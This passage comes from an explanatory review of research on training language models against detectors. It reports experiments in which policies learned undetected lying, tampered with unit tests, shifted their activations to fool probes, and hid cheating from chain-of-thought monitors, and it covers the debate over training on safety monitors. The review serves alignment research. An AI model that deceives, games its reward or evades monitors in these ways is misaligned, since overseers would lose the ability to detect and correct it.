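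$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_{\nu}(\text{remaining error}),$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which a trained policy could make an output more common than it was in ν. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of the labelled outputs but could make up 90% of the trained policy's, $C$ is at least 900. An error too rare to notice among the labels could then do great damage after training.

To make $C$ as small as possible, they consider every reward within a chosen distance of the detector's and the policy that each would produce. The envelope gives each output the highest probability that any of those policies gives it, and then rescales these values to sum to 1. In practice, a developer can sample from it as follows:

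1. Train a policy against the uncorrected detector.
2. Draw outputs from that policy, and keep each one with a probability that is higher for its rarer outputs.
3. Have experts label the outputs kept, and correct the detector.
4. Discard the first policy and train a new one from the reference model.

The first policy exposes the exploits, and the second step makes sure that the labels cover more than the most common one.

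In a controlled test, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and would have been wrong 37.7% of the time after training on the uncorrected judge. With 256 labels on the reference model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on answers sampled from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, and each would be dominant under some plausible reward, so about half of the envelope's samples were wrong.

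A more realistic test used Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs, so the model could score higher by inventing vital signs. GPT-5.6 models stood in for physicians and rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
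|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the reference model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A fabricated blood pressure reads as naturally as a real one, so this is evidence against evasion. The method mostly prevented harm and barely raised quality above its starting level. It also requires an extra training run and assumes that the truth lies within a known distance of the detector's scores, which the researchers acknowledge a developer usually can't verify.

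### Stopping on a held-out score

The simplest alternative is to let the policy over-optimise and keep a checkpoint from before it did. This needs a held-out score that tracks the target property. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested early stopping on two tasks, with a strong model standing in for a human expert. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. Ye and Benton measured the expert's score every 50 to 100 steps and went back to the previous checkpoint when it began to fall.

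Even with early stopping, training with the weak grader raised the expert's scores by only about 3 points out of 100, or 8% of the 39-point gain from training directly on those scores. On the other task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment research experiments, it achieved 39% of an 18-point gain. The turning point also varied between runs with the same data, so a developer can't find it once and reuse it.

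Ye and Benton got much better results when they updated the grader and continued training. On stories, training the grader at regular intervals to reproduce the expert's written feedback recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and the whole gain with three times fewer. For Haiku, it recovered the whole gain with ten times fewer. When the grader learned only the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation appeared within 200 steps of every update. Rewriting the grader's instructions instead took fewer resources but recovered at most 35% of the gain, and most of the expert samples were used to check for over-optimisation and choose between graders. They ran each method only once or twice.

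They also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is a reason to check often. Each check in the runs that rewrote the instructions took 100 expert samples. A held-out score can also miss some damage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, too much training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no score reveals reward hacking.

### What a developer needs to know first

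The methods differ most in the information they require before training, and this largely determines which form of over-optimisation they can prevent.

| Method | Needed in advance | Degeneration | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | Correlation between score and true quality | Yes | Only if the reference model rarely does it |
| BSPO | The detector's training data | Yes | Only if it looks unlike that data |
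| Online refiner | A model that can repair bad text | Yes | No |
| Cap on the score | The score that good text earns | If the bad text would exceed the cap | If the exploit would exceed the cap |
| Target with a quality score | An acceptable detector score and a sound quality measure | Yes | Only if the quality score notices it |
| Ensemble | Detectors with different errors | If one detector notices it | If one detector notices it |
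| R2M | A detector that already ranks well | Possibly | Possibly |
| Envelope sampling | Expert labels and a limit on the detector's error | If experts label quality | If experts can recognise it |
| Early stopping | A held-out score | If the score covers quality | If the score covers the target property |

Preventing evasion is harder because it requires information from outside the detector. If a veiled insult and a polite reply get the same score and are equally likely under the reference model, neither a chi-squared penalty nor a cap can favour the polite one.

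## Whether a detector stays valid after training on it

After training a model against a detector, a developer usually wants to keep using the detector to check the result and to monitor the deployed model. This works only if the detector is still valid, meaning that it still separates the trained model's outputs that have the target property from those that don't.

A good average score after training is not evidence that the detector is still valid. Suppose a lie detector catches 70% of lies and never flags an honest response. It scores 1,000 responses from a model before training, and 1,000 from each of two policies that training could produce.

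| | Lies | Flagged responses | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Policy that lies less | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Policy that evades the detector | 700 | 21 | 3% |

The detector flags 2.1% of responses from both trained policies, but it remains valid only for the more honest one.

Training can also make a detector's threshold unsuitable even though the detector still ranks lies above honest responses. If training lowers the typical score of a lie from 0.9 to 0.4 and that of an honest response from 0.2 to 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 now misses most lies, although the AUROC may not have changed. Lowering the threshold would fix this detector, but no threshold would fix one that scores lies and honest responses alike.

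To tell these cases apart, a developer needs reliably labelled responses from the trained policy, and needs more of them if training has made lies rare. Estimating a TPR of about 80% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 lies. If the policy lies 2% of the time, someone has to label about 3,200 responses to find that many.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They imagine a company with two kinds of labeller. The cheap ones prefer a lie to the truth unless they know it is a lie, while the expensive ones always recognise lies. The company trains a detector on a few labels from the expensive labellers, then sends them only the responses the detector flags.

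Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the facts include an app recommending unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts.

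The detector is a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the data, with an AUROC of 0.993. Moving its threshold changes the TPR. Cundy and Gleave gave a truthful response a reward of +1, a lie that the detector missed +2, and a lie that it caught −1. They then drew preference labels at random with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a missed lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie did so 12% of the time. (They print 5% for caught lies, but a difference of two points gives 12%.)

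The detector had no other role in training. DPO used the labels directly. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to score eight responses from the policy to each prompt. The reference model in both cases was Llama after supervised training on the chosen responses. GPT-4o judged whether the final responses were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

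These rewards favour lies that escape detection, but not careless lying. A policy whose lies the detector catches at the usual rate earns an average of 2 − 3 × TPR per lie, less than the reward for honesty if the TPR is above one third. At a TPR of 70%, the average is −0.1, so a policy that lies most of the time at that TPR has probably learned which lies escape detection.

GRPO produced such policies. When the TPR was below about 70%, more than 85% of responses were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. Three policies, each tested on 100 prompts, show the range of outcomes:

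| Training | TPR of the detector | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, Llama lied 22% of the time before this training. With GRPO, the policy switched abruptly from honesty to deception. Cundy and Gleave place the switch at a TPR of about 60% in one passage and at 70% or 75% in others. With DPO, which never scores the policy's new responses, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs.

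The detector was still somewhat useful on the policy that lied 93% of the time. Nearly all of that policy's responses scored below the training threshold, but many scored well above the truthful responses in the dataset. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would work badly for the DPO policy, because most of its responses were truthful and their scores had risen too.

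### The effect of the KL penalty

At a TPR of about 70%, roughly 90% of GRPO responses were undetected lies when the KL coefficient β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. At a TPR of about 90%, β mattered much less. Changing β made no significant difference to DPO, whose deception rate stayed below 10% at every β in a test with a TPR of about 90%.

Weak KL penalties also damaged the writing. At β = 0.001, every response followed the same template with a few phrases changed, while at the default of 0.1 the responses were varied and fluent. The KL penalty therefore limited both degeneration and detector evasion in this experiment.

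That is a better result than Liu and colleagues got with a language model judge, where none of the KL weights they tried helped. Two differences may explain it. Cundy and Gleave describe subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. Their rewards also span three points instead of nine, so the same β was a stronger constraint.

An example shows why staying close to an honest model helps. Suppose the reference model lies 30% of the time, the developer restricts it to responses that the detector does not flag, and there are again no false alarms. With a TPR of 70%, 70 honest responses and nine lies pass out of every 100, so lies make up 9/79, or 11%, of what passes. With a TPR of 90%, only three lies pass, or 3/73 (4%) of the total that passes.

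If all unflagged responses earn the same reward, any KL penalty favours this restricted model over one that writes only undetected lies, because it is closer to the reference model (at a TPR of 70%, 0.24 nats away instead of 2.4). But its honesty depends on the reference model's. If the reference model lied 80% of the time, the restricted model would still lie 55% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave's rewards make honesty harder to achieve, because an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth. At β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of an undetected lie relative to the truth are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the reference model's. Starting from the same reference model, the best policy would write undetected lies more than 99% of the time, whether the TPR was 70% or 90%. Yet the policies they trained at a TPR of about 90% were mostly honest.

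The reward model probably accounts for the difference. It had to learn from the labels which lies the detector misses, and at a high TPR there were few examples of these. If it can't distinguish missed lies from caught ones, it gives all lies a low score. Cundy and Gleave suggest the same explanation for the results at 90%.

Cundy and Gleave tested a second reward model that learned from the exact rewards, and with it the policy became honest only at TPRs above about 75%. As the detector's TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies this model recognised rose from 35% to 55%, and the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. They doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model fully explains the increase in deception. The exponential in the formula makes this explanation more plausible, because at β = 0.1, raising the learned reward for undetected lies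 by 0.3 multiplies their odds by 20.

Some of the honesty in this experiment may therefore have depended on a weak reward model. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would make the lies the detector misses easier to find even at a high TPR. But the detector's AUROC also rose, from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Deception showed no clear trend with size across policies of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all three were mostly honest at TPRs above 90%.

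Lowering the detector's threshold raises the TPR but also causes more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave tested a version of the scheme that penalised every flagged response without an expensive review, which would save 48,600 reviews in a typical case. Results were similar up to a TPR of about 90%, but above that, false alarms became common and deception increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalties on truthful responses may have given the reward model extra information about how the detector worked.

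The experiment has other limits. Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, so the penalty pulled the model towards a starting point that already favoured honesty. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful responses are, so the experiment can't show how much a strong penalty reduces usefulness. A fixed formula simulated the labellers, and the detector's training data came from the same distribution as the data it later labelled. Cundy and Gleave also doubt whether penalties this strong are practical for leading reasoning models, whose developers use increasingly low values of β.

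### Probes after toxicity training

Wehner and Fritz directly measured whether probes stayed valid after training in their toxicity experiments with Gemma-3-1B. They used three sets of probes: those used in training, two held-out probes trained on other comments before fine-tuning, and two probes trained afterwards on the fine-tuned model's activations. The last three columns give the AUROC of each set.

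| Training | Toxicity rate | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

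In the DPO runs, probes lost the most validity when training did not use them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe rewards the model for keeping the features the probe reads, because the model needs those features to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. DPO with a text classifier does not reward the model for keeping them.

It seems at least as likely that the text classifier became less valid. In the top row, it was the training target and also supplied the labels for every AUROC. If training pushed the policy towards replies that the classifier misjudged, an accurate probe would disagree with the classifier more often, and its AUROC would fall even if the probe had not got worse. Human labels on the same replies could show whether this happened.

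The numbers are also uncertain. With 100 replies, 11 of them toxic, an AUROC of 0.866 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Wehner and Fritz warn that their single-seed results are noisy, so the difference between one probe and ten may be due to chance.

In the supervised runs, gradients passed through the probe, which makes evasion easier. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, but retrained probes reached 0.973. The activations still contained information about toxicity, in a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can retrain a probe afterwards has little need for an ensemble. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 34 in all three supervised runs, so the penalty did not visibly harm the model's general ability to predict text.

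Toxicity is a convenient test case because a classifier or a person can label a reply from its text. Retraining a deception probe after fine-tuning requires knowing which of the new responses are deceptive, which is often what the developer needed the probe to find out. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether their policies stopped representing toxic replies internally or only stopped writing them.

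### Reading the probe on a frozen model

A probe can lose validity because training changes the policy's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, the hallucination study mentioned earlier, the interpretability company Goodfire avoided this during training by running the probes on a frozen copy of the starting model, Gemma-3-12B, while it processed the policy's text.

The method has several steps:

1. One probe locates factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94.
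2. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. A further probe scores the passage. There is one for retractions and one for corrections, each with an AUROC of 0.88.
4. Reinforcement learning uses that score as part of the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for these probes. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

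The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Training the policy to hallucinate less in the first place contributed only 10 percentage points. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made later claims more accurate, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so more than half of the 58% reduction did not require reinforcement learning.

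Goodfire's researchers multiplied the probe's score by the untrained model's scores for legibility and relevance, so a correction that scored well on the probe but was poorly written received little reward. They also used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60:40, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it.

Checks after training were mostly reassuring. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced hallucinations by making substantially fewer claims. In 1,000 comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained model's answers won 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed little, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Repeated corrections in the same answer sometimes made the text degenerate.

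The probes also seem to have retained much of their validity. After training, the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, and the success rate was almost the same whether the probes read the frozen model's activations or the trained model's. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, takes this as evidence that training changed the policy's behaviour more easily than its representations. The comparison used one random seed. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so the comparison would miss any error that the probes had learned from Gemini.

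Even with a frozen copy, the policy could still evade detection through its text by producing false statements that the frozen model's probes score well. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might lead to this. Their task also gave the policy no particular reason to hallucinate, whereas Cundy and Gleave rewarded every undetected lie with an extra point.

### Penalties when cheating pays

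In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a case in which the task reward and the detector conflict. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO and a KL penalty. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing its tests, but the policy could also get the 3 points by tampering with the tests. They subtracted a penalty when a detector flagged a response as cheating. They used two kinds of detector, a probe on the policy's current activations and a language model judge, and ran every condition with ten random seeds.

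Both detectors were highly accurate before training, but most of the policies still learned to cheat. Their real programming ability changed little and remained far below that of a model trained without the loophole.

To test whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by taking the correct answers and flipping 10% or 30% of them at random. These simulated detectors matched or outperformed the real ones, even some that had been more accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit a detector's errors only if they are systematic.

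With a 90% accurate simulated detector and a penalty of 3 points, honest attempts earn more reward on average than cheating. Cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, including penalties for false alarms. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 83%. Against a real detector, the policy can raise the average reward for cheating by finding cases that the detector misses.

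The probe lost validity in two stages. At first the policy exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, once cheating was common, the policy's activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. No gradient passed through the probe, so an ordinary reward can cause this shift when the probe reads the policy's own activations.

How the detector was used in training also mattered. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed it better, but they also increased the reward the policy could gain by evading the detector. When the penalty was proportional to the score and had double weight, the policy ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

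An alternative is to discard flagged responses, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them. With a probe, this completely prevented the shift in activations, though policies still cheated in ways that the probe had always missed. Discarding responses flagged by a judge brought no benefit. Easier problems also helped, by giving the policy more chances to earn reward honestly. Without a detector, all runs on the hard problems led to cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

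Wong and colleagues then combined the most promising changes on two other tasks. In a medical chat task that partly rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, they used lower thresholds and easier questions, along with either a stronger judge or discarding in place of penalties. These combinations reduced undue agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge reduced fabrication by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of fabrications in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned to fabricate.

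The experiments covered one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, and no method completely stopped the cheating without reducing performance.

### Held-out detectors can fail too

A held-out detector is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from those of the detector used in training.

Wong and colleagues tested this on the programming task by training against one judge, Qwen3 235B, and then applying three judges that were not used in training to the results. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the others fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1). These figures come from three training runs, and their confidence intervals are wide (12% to 48% for GLM 5.1). All four judges were language models with the same instructions, so some shared weaknesses are unsurprising.

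Testing the judges before training would not have revealed this, because all four had similar accuracy on a fixed set of examples. But the policy trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems honestly, while the one trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

A held-out detector of a different kind, such as a probe when training used a judge, might share fewer of the training detector's mistakes. This is not safe to assume, because changes in how the policy writes also change the activations that a probe uses. The developer can check by independently labelling some of the trained policy's outputs and measuring the held-out detector's error rates on them.

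Using a held-out detector too often also makes it less reliable. A developer who tries one training method after another until a model passes is using the detector to select the final model. This applies much less optimisation pressure than thousands of gradient steps, but a pass on the fiftieth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

### The dispute over training on safety detectors

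Some researchers think that developers should never train on the detectors they rely on for safety. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that cautiously favours some training of this kind, collects the main arguments. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and use any method of inspecting how the model produced that output only for monitoring. A developer who ignores this advice could lose the ability to see misbehaviour just when a model has learned to hide it.

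An OpenAI experiment supports this concern. Researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model kept cheating without revealing it there. But as the commenter Josh Levy pointed out, the monitor did not see the model's actions, so hiding the intention may have been easier than solving the problem. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to use its reasoning to get harmful code past a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not past both together. UK AISI's experiments complicate these results, because a KL penalty on the reasoning can make it less faithful even when no detector reads it.

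Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the programming study, defends research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that all training optimises a stand-in for what developers want, and that internals may make some goals easier to specify, such as doing something for the right reasons. Whether internals are a worse target than outputs is an empirical question. Nanda is unsure that using them to train leading models would be beneficial overall, and sees the research as a longer-term bet.

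Bronson Schoen replied that the important issue is having a held-out detector. If a developer trains on a model's behaviour, its reasoning and internals remain available as a check. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide it there too, and no deeper level is left to inspect. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful method is safe until somebody proves otherwise, when they should have to prove that it is safe. Nanda answered that internals are not a single thing, and one kind of probe may still work after another has failed.

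The two sides differ less over what would count as a safe procedure than the word "forbidden" suggests.

| Position | What training may use | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Final outputs only | Keep reasoning and internals for monitoring |
| Schoen | Signals that leave a deeper level untouched | A held-out detector that training has not compromised |
| Nanda | Possibly a frozen probe | Train a new probe afterwards, and avoid retraining the old one during the run |
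| Cundy and Gleave | Detectors with a TPR above 90%, preferably with DPO | A strong penalty towards an honest model, and held-out monitoring |
| *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* | Several different detectors | Hold some back, and probably do not deploy a model caught scheming |

John Wentworth would accept none of these. Wentworth objects even to training on judgements of a model's outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would prefer to understand a model's internals well enough to write the intended goal into them directly. The essay replies that current training methods have worked moderately well, and that editing a network's goals directly looks intractable.

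Matt MacDermott suggests using a detector to reject finished models instead of training on it. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the detector is easy to circumvent and the developer trains on it, every model learns to pass, and the chance that a given model is aligned stays at 10%. If the developer instead discards models that fail and tries other ideas, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A second detector with the same error rates would raise that chance to 90% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would not change it if it made the same mistakes.

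This is the same calculation as restricting a reference model to the responses that a lie detector does not flag. A strong KL penalty keeps training close to that kind of filtering, while a weak one lets the policy move towards responses the detector misses. Steven Byrnes doubts that this compromise can last if a model keeps learning after deployment. Byrnes expects powerful optimisation to find ways around any fixed judge. If optimisation is too weak to do that, the model may eventually drift so far from its original good behaviour that small corrections can't bring it back.
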